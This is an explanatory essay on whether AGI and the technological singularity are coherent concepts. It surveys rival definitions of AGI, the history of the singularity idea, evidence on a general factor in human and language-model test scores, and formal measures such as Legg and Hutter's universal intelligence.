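# Are the concepts of AGI and a technological singularity coherent?

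## What do AGI and the singularity mean, and what would make them incoherent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad competence, most often at or above human level. The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that ordinary expectations fail. The two ideas have separate origins, but writers have linked them since the 1990s because many expect AGI to cause the singularity. AI companies now name AGI as their goal, investors have put enormous sums into it, and forecasters publish dates for its arrival.

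People may not agree on what they are funding and forecasting. In March 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) wrote in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an essay for the journal *Science*, that AI researchers were hotly debating what AGI means, "or whether it means anything coherent at all". People who call AGI or the singularity incoherent are making several quite different complaints, and the history and rival definitions make these easier to tell apart.

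### Where "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. The paper argues that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would destabilise relations between armed powers. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that at least match the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. He added that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks ranging from organising a mine to planning a battle.

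The term reached the AI field by another route, through people who didn't know of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their provisional title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The editors decided against the existing phrase "strong AI" partly because its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed a rude thing to call the work of people who had built a chess machine as strong as Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they had minds really have them.

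The word "general" distinguished AGI from the working AI of the period, which was narrow, meaning built for one kind of task. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, writing in 2026, gives the examples of reading postal codes, detecting card fraud and filtering spam. She argues that as long as every existing system was far from anything a person might call AGI, the term was useful for marking that difference, even without specifying what would qualify. Goertzel acknowledges weaknesses in the name, writing that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, since every real system is better at some problems than at others, and that nobody has an entirely clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

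### What the definitions measure

Later authors have tried to define the end point, but they disagree about what to measure to tell whether a machine has reached it.

One way to define AGI is by paid work. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gubrud's wording is similar in spirit, and so is the "employment test" that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005, which measures the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Such definitions are attractive because wages and jobs leave records. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that OpenAI's phrase leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object that a test of this kind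 treats unpaid work as worth less than paid work. It would count a nanny's care of a child but not a parent's. OpenAI has since become less specific. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but he doesn't define the term.

A second group of authors measures cognitive breadth. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scheme that grades a system separately on how well it performs and on how wide a range of tasks it performs. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds. A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system can score high on performance but low on generality, as DeepMind's Go program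 AlphaGo does. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the scheme grades autonomy separately from these thresholds, as a matter of how people and the system work together, whereas OpenAI includes autonomy in its definition of AGI.

Google DeepMind's more recent proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides breadth into ten cognitive faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. People and machines would take the same tests, and the machine's position among the people would be plotted for each faculty. The proposal considers only what a system accomplishes, not what goes on inside it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks,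 Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses ten components, taken from a standard theory of human mental abilities. Its list differs from DeepMind's in including mathematics, reading and writing, and auditory processing, and in having no separate heading for attention or metacognition. Each component contributes a tenth of the total score, and 100 per cent is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so they don't claim that a machine with full marks could do most paid work.

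Even definitions of AGI that measure breadth use different human standards. DeepMind's levels compare AI with skilled adults, Burnell and colleagues with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and Hendrycks and colleagues with one well-educated adult.

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that measuring skill at all is a mistake, because a developer with unlimited training data, or enough built-in knowledge, can make a system good at any chosen task without making it able to cope with anything new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and go through the same amount of experience, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up with more skill over a stated range of tasks, allowing for how far those tasks depart from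 what it has met before. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes AGI in his sense as a system that efficiently picks up new skills and solves novel problems that its makers neither designed nor trained it for.

At the start of their book, Pennachin and Goertzel describe a program that solves varied problems in varied domains, but also controls itself and has its own thoughts, worries, feelings and dispositions. Gubrud had explicitly said that AGI did not need much of this.

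Two imaginary machines show how much these standards differ. The first does nearly every paid job without supervision, after training on a vast number of examples of each, but it can learn nothing further and has no inner life. It satisfies OpenAI's definition but fails both Chollet's and that of Pennachin and Goertzel. The second can learn any trade in a week but has not yet learned one. It does well by Chollet's standard but at first fails OpenAI's, because it doesn't yet outperform anyone at any job.

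Other authors classify definitions of AGI differently. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts them into those that count tasks, those that require learning to carry over to new tasks, those that list capabilities and those that posit a single underlying mechanism. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sort them by the choices behind each definition, such as whether bodily skill matters. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI exclude physical tasks, for example, while a test that goes back to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires the machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. There is no standard classification, and some definitions fit more than one category.

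### Four senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved, often because its value goes to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1957) applied the word to history in a draft obituary of his friend John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This sense of the singularity is about accelerating change, and Ulam's sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation.

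The idea of such machines comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so he expected it to design better machines, which would do the same in turn. He called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion".

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) combined Ulam's word with Good's machine and put a new emphasis on the limits of prediction. He called the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers like him had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future, because even their most careful extrapolations soon ran into things they could not know. Vinge distinguished this idea from von Neumann's,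 since he thought that without superhuman intelligence there would be a glut of technical riches but no singularity. Gubrud cited Vinge's paper four years later, a few paragraphs after introducing "artificial general intelligence", so the two terms have appeared together from the start.

In *The Six Epochs*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a period during which technological change transforms human life irreversibly and people merge with their machines. He says explicitly that growth rates will stay finite throughout and will look vertical only to people who have not enhanced themselves, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

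### Five charges

Strictly speaking, a concept is incoherent if its conditions contradict one another or if no stable condition would make it apply. In ordinary argument, people use the word more broadly, for at least five different objections, and a reply that answers one often leaves the others unanswered.

The most serious kind of incoherence is contradiction. A round square is impossible because its two conditions exclude each other, which we can know without looking for one. The only remedy is to give up a condition. On Goertzel's account, a real machine that was general in the sense of having no limitations would be similarly impossible, but he rejects that reading of "general". The singularity seems more vulnerable to contradiction. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguishes three schools of thought about it, which roughly follow Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, and finds that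 their modest claims support one another while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends the historical growth of computing power in a smooth curve to 2099, well after smarter-than-human AI arrives, cannot also hold that everything after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. But a person can avoid this conflict by holding only one of the two theses.

That suggests a milder problem, ambiguity. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. Both meanings are coherent, and people can avoid confusion by using separate words or saying which sense they mean. Otherwise, an argument can start with one sense and end with another. For instance, someone might cite faster computer chips as evidence for a "singularity" and conclude that nobody can foresee what comes after it. The same can happen with "AGI". In Musser's September 2026 report, *AI labs are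 claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that many people who use the term now mean superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in most or all respects), while others are asking whether a machine is conscious.

A term can still be vague after we choose one of its senses. A thousand grains of sand may make a heap and three do not, but removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, and no further fact about the sand would settle the cases in between. People can stipulate a boundary, which philosophers call a precisification, or leave the word as it is and use it for the clear cases. "Most economically valuable work" is vague in this way, since it might mean 51 per cent or 90. DeepMind's percentile levels are in effect a series of stipulated boundaries. Much of language is vague, so vagueness alone is a weak reason to call a concept incoherent.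 Toner, who wants people to stop saying "AGI", grants that love, life and justice are fuzzy too.

A term with a missing parameter is different from a vague term. "The pharmacy is to the left" has no truth value until someone specifies what it is to the left of and which way the listener is facing. Measuring the street more finely would not help. Once those details are supplied, the sentence may be exact, whereas "heap" remains vague. "General" and "human-level" also have missing parameters, since the first needs a range of tasks and the second needs a group of humans for comparison. Chollet includes the range of tasks in his definition because he holds that intelligence is always relative to a scope. The definitions of cognitive breadth supply three different human baselines. The terms become incoherent in the strict sense only if neither the speakers nor the context supplies the missing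 parameters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a reason to expect that agreement will be hard to reach. In their view, a choice of tasks expresses a judgement about what is worth doing, so people with different values will choose differently, and no technical finding will show that one of them is wrong.

Whether AGI and the singularity are coherent concepts is a separate question from whether either is likely. A human being living to two hundred is improbable, but everyone understands what it would mean. In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and a reader who thinks his dates were wrong has understood him well enough to disagree. Similarly, a perfect definition of AGI would not make it arrive sooner. But calling something improbable assumes that some condition would count as its happening, and when that condition is unsettled, people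 may be estimating the probability of different things. A forecaster who expects machines to do most office work by 2035 may not disagree with one who expects no machine to have feelings by 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences of definition.

Reference failure, in which a term has a clear meaning but nothing fits it, is the closest to a factual error. Eighteenth-century chemists used "phlogiston" to mean a substance that burning materials give off. The word had a clear role in their theory, but more precise measurement showed that no such substance exists. Redefining the word would not have saved the theory. The concept was still coherent, which is why "there is no phlogiston" is true rather than meaningless.

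This charge doesn't apply to AGI merely because nobody has built one, or because people dispute whether anybody has. There is nothing wrong with the phrase "the first person on Mars", though it fits no one yet. The charge has to be about something the term presupposes already exists, and the natural candidate is general intelligence itself. Goertzel liked the name "AGI" partly because it echoes the *g* factor, which psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report a long-standing criticism of that inference, which is that the statistics fit other causal arrangements as well as they fit a single common cause. One can instead treat *g* as shorthand for the correlations, with no claim about what produces them. Definitions of AGI that only count tasks or jobs lose little by likewise making no claim about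 an underlying cause. But if AGI means a machine that has the very thing that makes people intelligent in general, it matters more whether such a thing exists.

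## Is there a general intelligence for a machine to have?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, of the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston and the aether (the medium physicists once thought carried light waves). She calls it "an outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real" and says a richer scientific frame can better explain whatever it used to explain. Vallor spoke about AGI in October 2025 at the Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025) and summed up her case this way in an online post. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), on the science blog 4gravitons, quotes and answers that post. In the abstract of a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, Vallor asks scientists to help drive the concept out of research and policy. Instead of asking when AGI will arrive, she would ask which cluster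 of capabilities people and the planet need but lack.

As 4gravitons recounts the argument, some researchers used to think humans had a single general capacity, which a machine would have to reproduce. Scientists now break intelligence down into many capabilities, which can be present in different ways. If these capabilities explain everything the general capacity was supposed to explain, the general capacity is no longer needed as an explanation.

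The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, she says, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She thinks that different problems require different abilities and that these abilities interfere with one another. The Santa Fe Institute's *Transmission versus truth*, an announcement of one of her lectures, describes how children explore widely, adults exploit what they know to gather resources, and older people care for others and pass on culture. The motives and computations that suit one stage are in tension with those that suit the others. According to King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence*, Gopnik sees current AI as strong in the adult kind of intelligence, the pursuit of a set goal.

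### What g shows about people

The usual evidence against both of them is the *g* factor, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. It is based on positive correlations between mental tests, a pattern that has held up well. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the pattern appears across populations and cultures, and that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores. When psychologists extract *g* from separately constructed sets of tests, the results correlate at more than 0.95. *g* also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. If abilities merely interfered with one another, we might expect people who did well on one test to do badly on others.

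A small example shows where *g* comes from. Suppose that a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern puzzles, and that their scores correlate as follows (1 would mean that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they have no linear relation):

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
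| Puzzles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the three tests are scaled so that the scores on each have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, the total variance is 3. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the three scores that captures as much of this total as possible. Here the best weights are equal, and the component has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, or 67 per cent of the total. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would capture only 33 per cent.

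Factor analysis, a closely related method, sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test and models only what the tests share. A single factor that correlates at about 0.71 with each test reproduces every correlation in the table, because any two tests would then correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. This factor, the *g* of our three tests, accounts for 50 per cent of the variance, whereas the previous method gave 67 per cent for the same table. Percentages from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

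Two different populations could produce this table. In the first, one ability contributes to all three tests, and the rest of each score comes from talents specific to that test. In the second, people have three unrelated abilities: memory, concentration and a feel for rules. Vocabulary draws equally on memory and concentration, arithmetic on concentration and the feel for rules, and puzzles on the feel for rules and memory. Any two tests share one of their two abilities, so they correlate at 0.5, but no ability contributes to all three. A psychologist with only the scores would find the same *g* in both populations.

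Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of the second kind in 1916. Others have since suggested that separate abilities help one another develop during childhood, which would also make them correlate. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) compares inferring from intelligent behaviour an inner property that produces it with Molière's joke about a sleeping potion that works because of its "dormitive principle".

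Even psychological *g* would explain only how people differ. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and *g* would disappear, but people could still read, count and solve puzzles. How one person does all three is a separate question, and the one that matters for building a machine that can do them.

For a similar reason, *g* does not refute Gopnik. Trade-offs within each person can coexist with positive correlations between people. A household that spends more on its car has less to spend on its home, but across a city, households with expensive cars tend to have expensive homes because some households have more money than others. Vallor's richer frame also has to explain the correlations, and Thomson's theory and its successors are attempts to explain them.

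### A common factor in machines

Researchers have recently run the same analysis on AI systems, treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks) as a test. In late 2025 Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed the scores behind an index that combines thirty-nine benchmarks. The first component explained about half of the variance, and models that scored high on it tended to do well on all the benchmarks.

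Other studies have found that a single factor accounts for a larger share of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75 per cent. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with complete results on twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79 per cent. Both studies took their scores from the same public leaderboard, so their findings aren't independent.

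A general factor leaves less variation unexplained in models than in human testing, but the remainder isn't pure noise. Epoch AI's second component, which was borderline statistically significant, separated models that are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks from models that are good at vision and mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised it as a measure of how much a model resembles Claude, Anthropic's model family. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three quarters of the possible scores missing. They predicted hidden scores best with two factors, one for general capability and one that contrasted performance on long documents and coding with performance on web research and competition mathematics.

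The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu kept only those larger than random data would produce, which left one. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applied a looser rule to 60 models and 44 benchmarks and found eight.

Krakauer looked for trade-offs between abilities by removing the common factor from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. This first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. After he removed it, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, and the average across all ten was −0.24. He concludes, much like Gopnik, that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, the negative correlations mostly follow from the arithmetic. Removing a component that is close to a plain average leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model, so a model that is above its own average on one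 test has to be below it on another. With five tests, that alone would make the average correlation about −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

Some evidence also suggests that the models' common factor differs from the human one. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes. Psychologists use it to measure the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Scores on the image version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. But the study included only ten models, so the true correlation could be much higher, and a combined score from Raven's and two other psychological tests did correlate strongly with the benchmark average.

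### One ability, or size and shared training?

The obvious explanation for the models' common factor is size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared, and it correlated with the models' number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained.

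Kearns's single dominant factor was less robust. When he allowed for scores flattening out near the bottom and top of the scale, he found two factors of similar weight instead, whether or not he also included size. A similar adjustment made the first factor more dominant in Zhu's data, which is a reason not to rely on any one percentage.

Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, so Zhu controlled for release date instead. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and as Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* points out, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The correction reduced the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the margin of error includes no reduction. In Krakauer's smaller sample, the first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent. He also argues that the common factor has been weakening since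 2024 as developers specialise. His lowest figure, 64 per cent, comes from four models, too few for a significance test.

A common factor seems to survive these corrections, but that doesn't show that it is a single ability. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer notes that this could make their scores correlate without any shared mechanism. He also describes an earlier study of 591 models in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a dominant factor. They interpreted it as achievement, or acquired knowledge, because they saw little sign of an ability to reason about novel problems.

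Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. The Claude component is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

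Some evidence points the other way. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment in which every model got some practice on a benchmark before being scored on it. Two mathematics benchmarks that had ranked the models differently then agreed much more closely, which suggests that unequal preparation had been hiding a common factor. But the deep world requires such agreement between fields as different as mathematics and negotiation. A better test would be whether the common factor also predicts performance on a task unlike anything in a model's training. Outsiders can't easily run that test because they don't know what was in the training data.

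### "AGI" without an inner faculty

Even if the critics are right that no single capacity underlies intelligent performance in people or machines, the term "AGI" might still be meaningful. It could work like the word "athletic", which describes people who run, jump and throw well and pick up new sports quickly. No single organ makes them athletic, training for endurance can interfere with training for strength, and a physiologist would rather talk about muscle fibres and oxygen uptake. Some people are still athletic, because the word describes what they can do without explaining how they do it.

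4gravitons argues that AGI makes sense as a description of a product, while conceding that general intelligence may be a mirage as a scientific goal, partly because no rule of thumb works for every problem. Handling text takes many separate capabilities, and no program has all of them, but we still know what a word processor is because it took over enough of the work to change what offices hire people to do. An AGI would do the same for a much broader set of tasks.

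The phlogiston theory, which Vallor uses as a comparison, is therefore only one precedent. Physicists gave up caloric, the fluid they had thought heat was, but kept the word "heat" because anyone could identify hot things without the theory. Definitions of AGI based on performance can likewise do without an inner faculty, so Vallor's objection applies in full only to definitions that require a single mechanism behind all intelligent performance.

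However, someone who accepts the functional reply can no longer explain a machine's success by saying that it has general intelligence, any more than athleticism explains why somebody jumps high. They also can't easily infer from the tasks a machine has passed how it will do on tasks nobody has tried. We rightly make this inference about people because we know a lot about which human abilities go together, but we have to find that out separately for machines. Zeng and Papailiopoulos can typically use a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its other published scores to within about four points, which is impressive, but those are the kinds of test that developers already report. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models, so putting both on one scale of difficulty is questionable.

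The idea of intelligence as a single quantity, of which a machine could have twice as much as a person, is also doubtful. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless all intelligences fall in a single order from lower to higher. Some comparisons are still possible without one. A decathlete who beats a rival in all ten events is better at the decathlon however the events are weighted. If each wins five, which of them is better depends on how much each event counts.

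## Can generality be defined without choosing a set of tasks?

Calling a machine "general" is incomplete without saying which tasks count and how much each one counts. In the decathlon, a points table fixes how much a good long jump is worth against a good 1500 metres, so officials can name a winner even when two athletes win five events each. There is no agreed table for intelligence. The simplest way to avoid choosing tasks would be to include every possible task and count them all equally.

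### Counting every task equally

This idea runs into the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready made famous in the 1990s. Roughly, when every possible problem counts equally, every method of learning does equally well on average. A tiny case can be checked by hand. Suppose that there are two inputs, *a* and *b*, and that an unknown function gives each of them the value 0 or 1. There are four such functions. A predictor sees the value at *a* and has to guess the value at *b*:

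| Value at *a* | Value at *b* | Guess "same again" | Guess "the opposite" | Always guess 0 | Always guess 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong | wrong | right |

These are the only predictors that don't use chance, and each is right about two of the four functions. More evidence doesn't help. With ten inputs there are 1,024 functions, and after a predictor has seen nine values, two functions still fit, one giving 0 for the tenth input and the other giving 1.

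The result is less surprising given that equal weighting treats the values as unrelated coin tosses, so the past carries no information about the future. If the two constant functions instead have 40 per cent of the weight each and the other two have 10 per cent each, "same again" is right 80 per cent of the time and "the opposite" only 20 per cent. Equal weights are therefore one choice among many, and a peculiar one, because no learner can do better than chance under them.

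*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) concludes that learning cannot be general independently of a distribution of tasks. This follows, since a good learner is good because its built-in assumptions suit the problems it meets. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that no machine could satisfy a definition of AGI that covers everything computable, because a machine that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each.

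Tasks with a common structure can be learned together. A child who has learned column addition can add any two numbers that fit on the page, including billions of pairs the child has never practised. The argument about energy holds only if every task needs its own share of energy. That would be true of the functions in the table, which have no common structure when they all count equally, but it isn't true of most tasks that people care about.

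### Weighting tasks by their simplicity

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter tried to keep every task while giving up equal weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

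Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward, possibly with some randomness. E contains all the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

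The remaining term, K(μ), determines each environment's weight. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low despite earning a high reward at chess, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in almost all the others. Legg and Hutter remark that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, whereas Deep Blue would need help from its engineers.

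Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, for k from 1 to 4, but then gives 58. That answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity. Their weighting also answers the no-free-lunch objection, since the theorems assume that all environments are weighted equally. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

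No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test. This does not make the definition incoherent, because a quantity can be definite even if nobody can calculate it.

The reference machine is a more serious problem. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a description of the whole game is very short, so chess gets a large weight. Legg and Hutter reply that the choice hardly matters. Any such machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K, and for reasonable machines the program will be short. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a translation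 program of only a hundred bits could change a weight by a factor of 2^100.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of weights can affect an agent's score. They use a slightly different version of the measure, in which scores run from 0 to 1 and later rewards count for less. One of their examples amounts to an environment with two buttons. An agent that presses the left button first gets the maximum reward for ever, and one that presses the right button first gets nothing for ever. They show that the rules permit weights that give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total. Every agent that starts with the left button then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the right one scores below 0.001, however well or badly they would do in other environments. Favouring an environment with the buttons swapped reverses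 the ranking.

Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen to any agent. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier, always takes the best action according to the weights of a given reference machine, so it gets the top score on that machine. For any AIXI there are other weights under which it scores almost zero while some rivals score almost 1. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can be brought arbitrarily close to the top score by choosing suitable weights. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". The necessary change in weights can also be small by Legg and Hutter's standards. In the example with two buttons, every other environment keeps a thousandth of its weight, which is equivalent to making its description about ten bits longer.

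Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that a predictor with a badly chosen machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees the right answer after every guess. An agent sees only the results of its own actions. If its initial weights lead it to expect disaster from every unfamiliar action, it may never try one and never find out that it was wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that designers can reduce the difficulty by making the agent explore more. That improves the agent, but we would still have to choose a machine for scoring it.

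We could try to exclude contrived machines and keep a natural one. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined machines simulating one another, with easier simulations more likely, and looked for a stable distribution that would single out the natural machines, but no such distribution exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that need short programs to translate to and from some ordinary machine, but this requires choosing which machine is ordinary. Legg and Hutter's measure is coherent, since every agent has exactly one score once the machine is fixed. But it still depends on a choice of tasks, because the choice of machine determines how much each task counts.

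### Putting the choices into the definition

Majumdar states the choices openly. He writes the claim that an agent A is an AGI as AGI(A | task family, distribution, performance measure, budget). The task family might be all the work an accounting firm receives, and the distribution would give the probability of each task. The performance measure scores the agent's work on each task, and the budget limits its computing power, memory, practice, time and use of tools.

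An agent must satisfy nine axioms. The most important for what follows is breadth, which requires the agent to reach a set standard on all but a permitted fraction of tasks drawn at random from the distribution. It must also learn new tasks with limited practice, use experience with some tasks to do better on new ones, combine tasks it can already do separately, and cope with small changes to a task. The other four axioms concern autonomy, using tools, knowing how likely it is to succeed, and keeping within constraints. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI that don't specify the distribution are "not false but undefined". He supports this with theorems that vary considerably in strength.

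According to his relativity theorem, the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes a task that the agent does well and a task that it does badly, and gives all the weight to one or the other. Strictly, this argument works only for the axioms about the level of performance. A good score on one task doesn't establish the axiom on experience, for example, because that axiom compares a practised agent with an unpractised one. But if some agent satisfies all nine axioms under some distribution, the theorem still holds for that agent, because we can move all the weight to a task it fails.

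Even when repaired, the theorem has little bearing on practical disputes. A distribution with only one task hardly tests breadth, and nobody proposes to define AGI that way. People disagree about whether to weight tasks by wages, by hours worked or by what schools teach. The theorem doesn't show whether any machine would qualify as AGI under one of these weightings but not another. A machine that succeeds at nearly everything on every list would qualify under all of them.

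Majumdar also shows that an agent's lowest average score across all possible distributions of tasks equals its score on its worst task. He takes this to rule out any notion of AGI that doesn't depend on a distribution. But "succeeds at every task in the family" needs no distribution and is well defined, as he accepts elsewhere. He objects that adding one malicious task to the family would disqualify any agent. That makes the condition too strict to be useful, but not undefined, and it still depends on a family of tasks.

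In his fragility theorem, Majumdar claims that if an agent fails at any task, "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution of tasks can make it stop being an AGI. His proof doesn't establish this, because it works only for changes larger than the permitted failure rate. Suppose an agent must succeed at 95 per cent of tasks and succeeds at 99 per cent. If we take a fraction *x* of the weight from the whole distribution and give it to a task the agent fails, its failure rate becomes 0.01(1 − *x*) + *x*. This exceeds the permitted 0.05 only when *x* is greater than about 0.04, so smaller changes don't disqualify the agent. An agent at exactly 95 per cent could fail after the slightest change, but so could a student exactly on the pass mark of an exam, and that doesn't make passing an incoherent idea.

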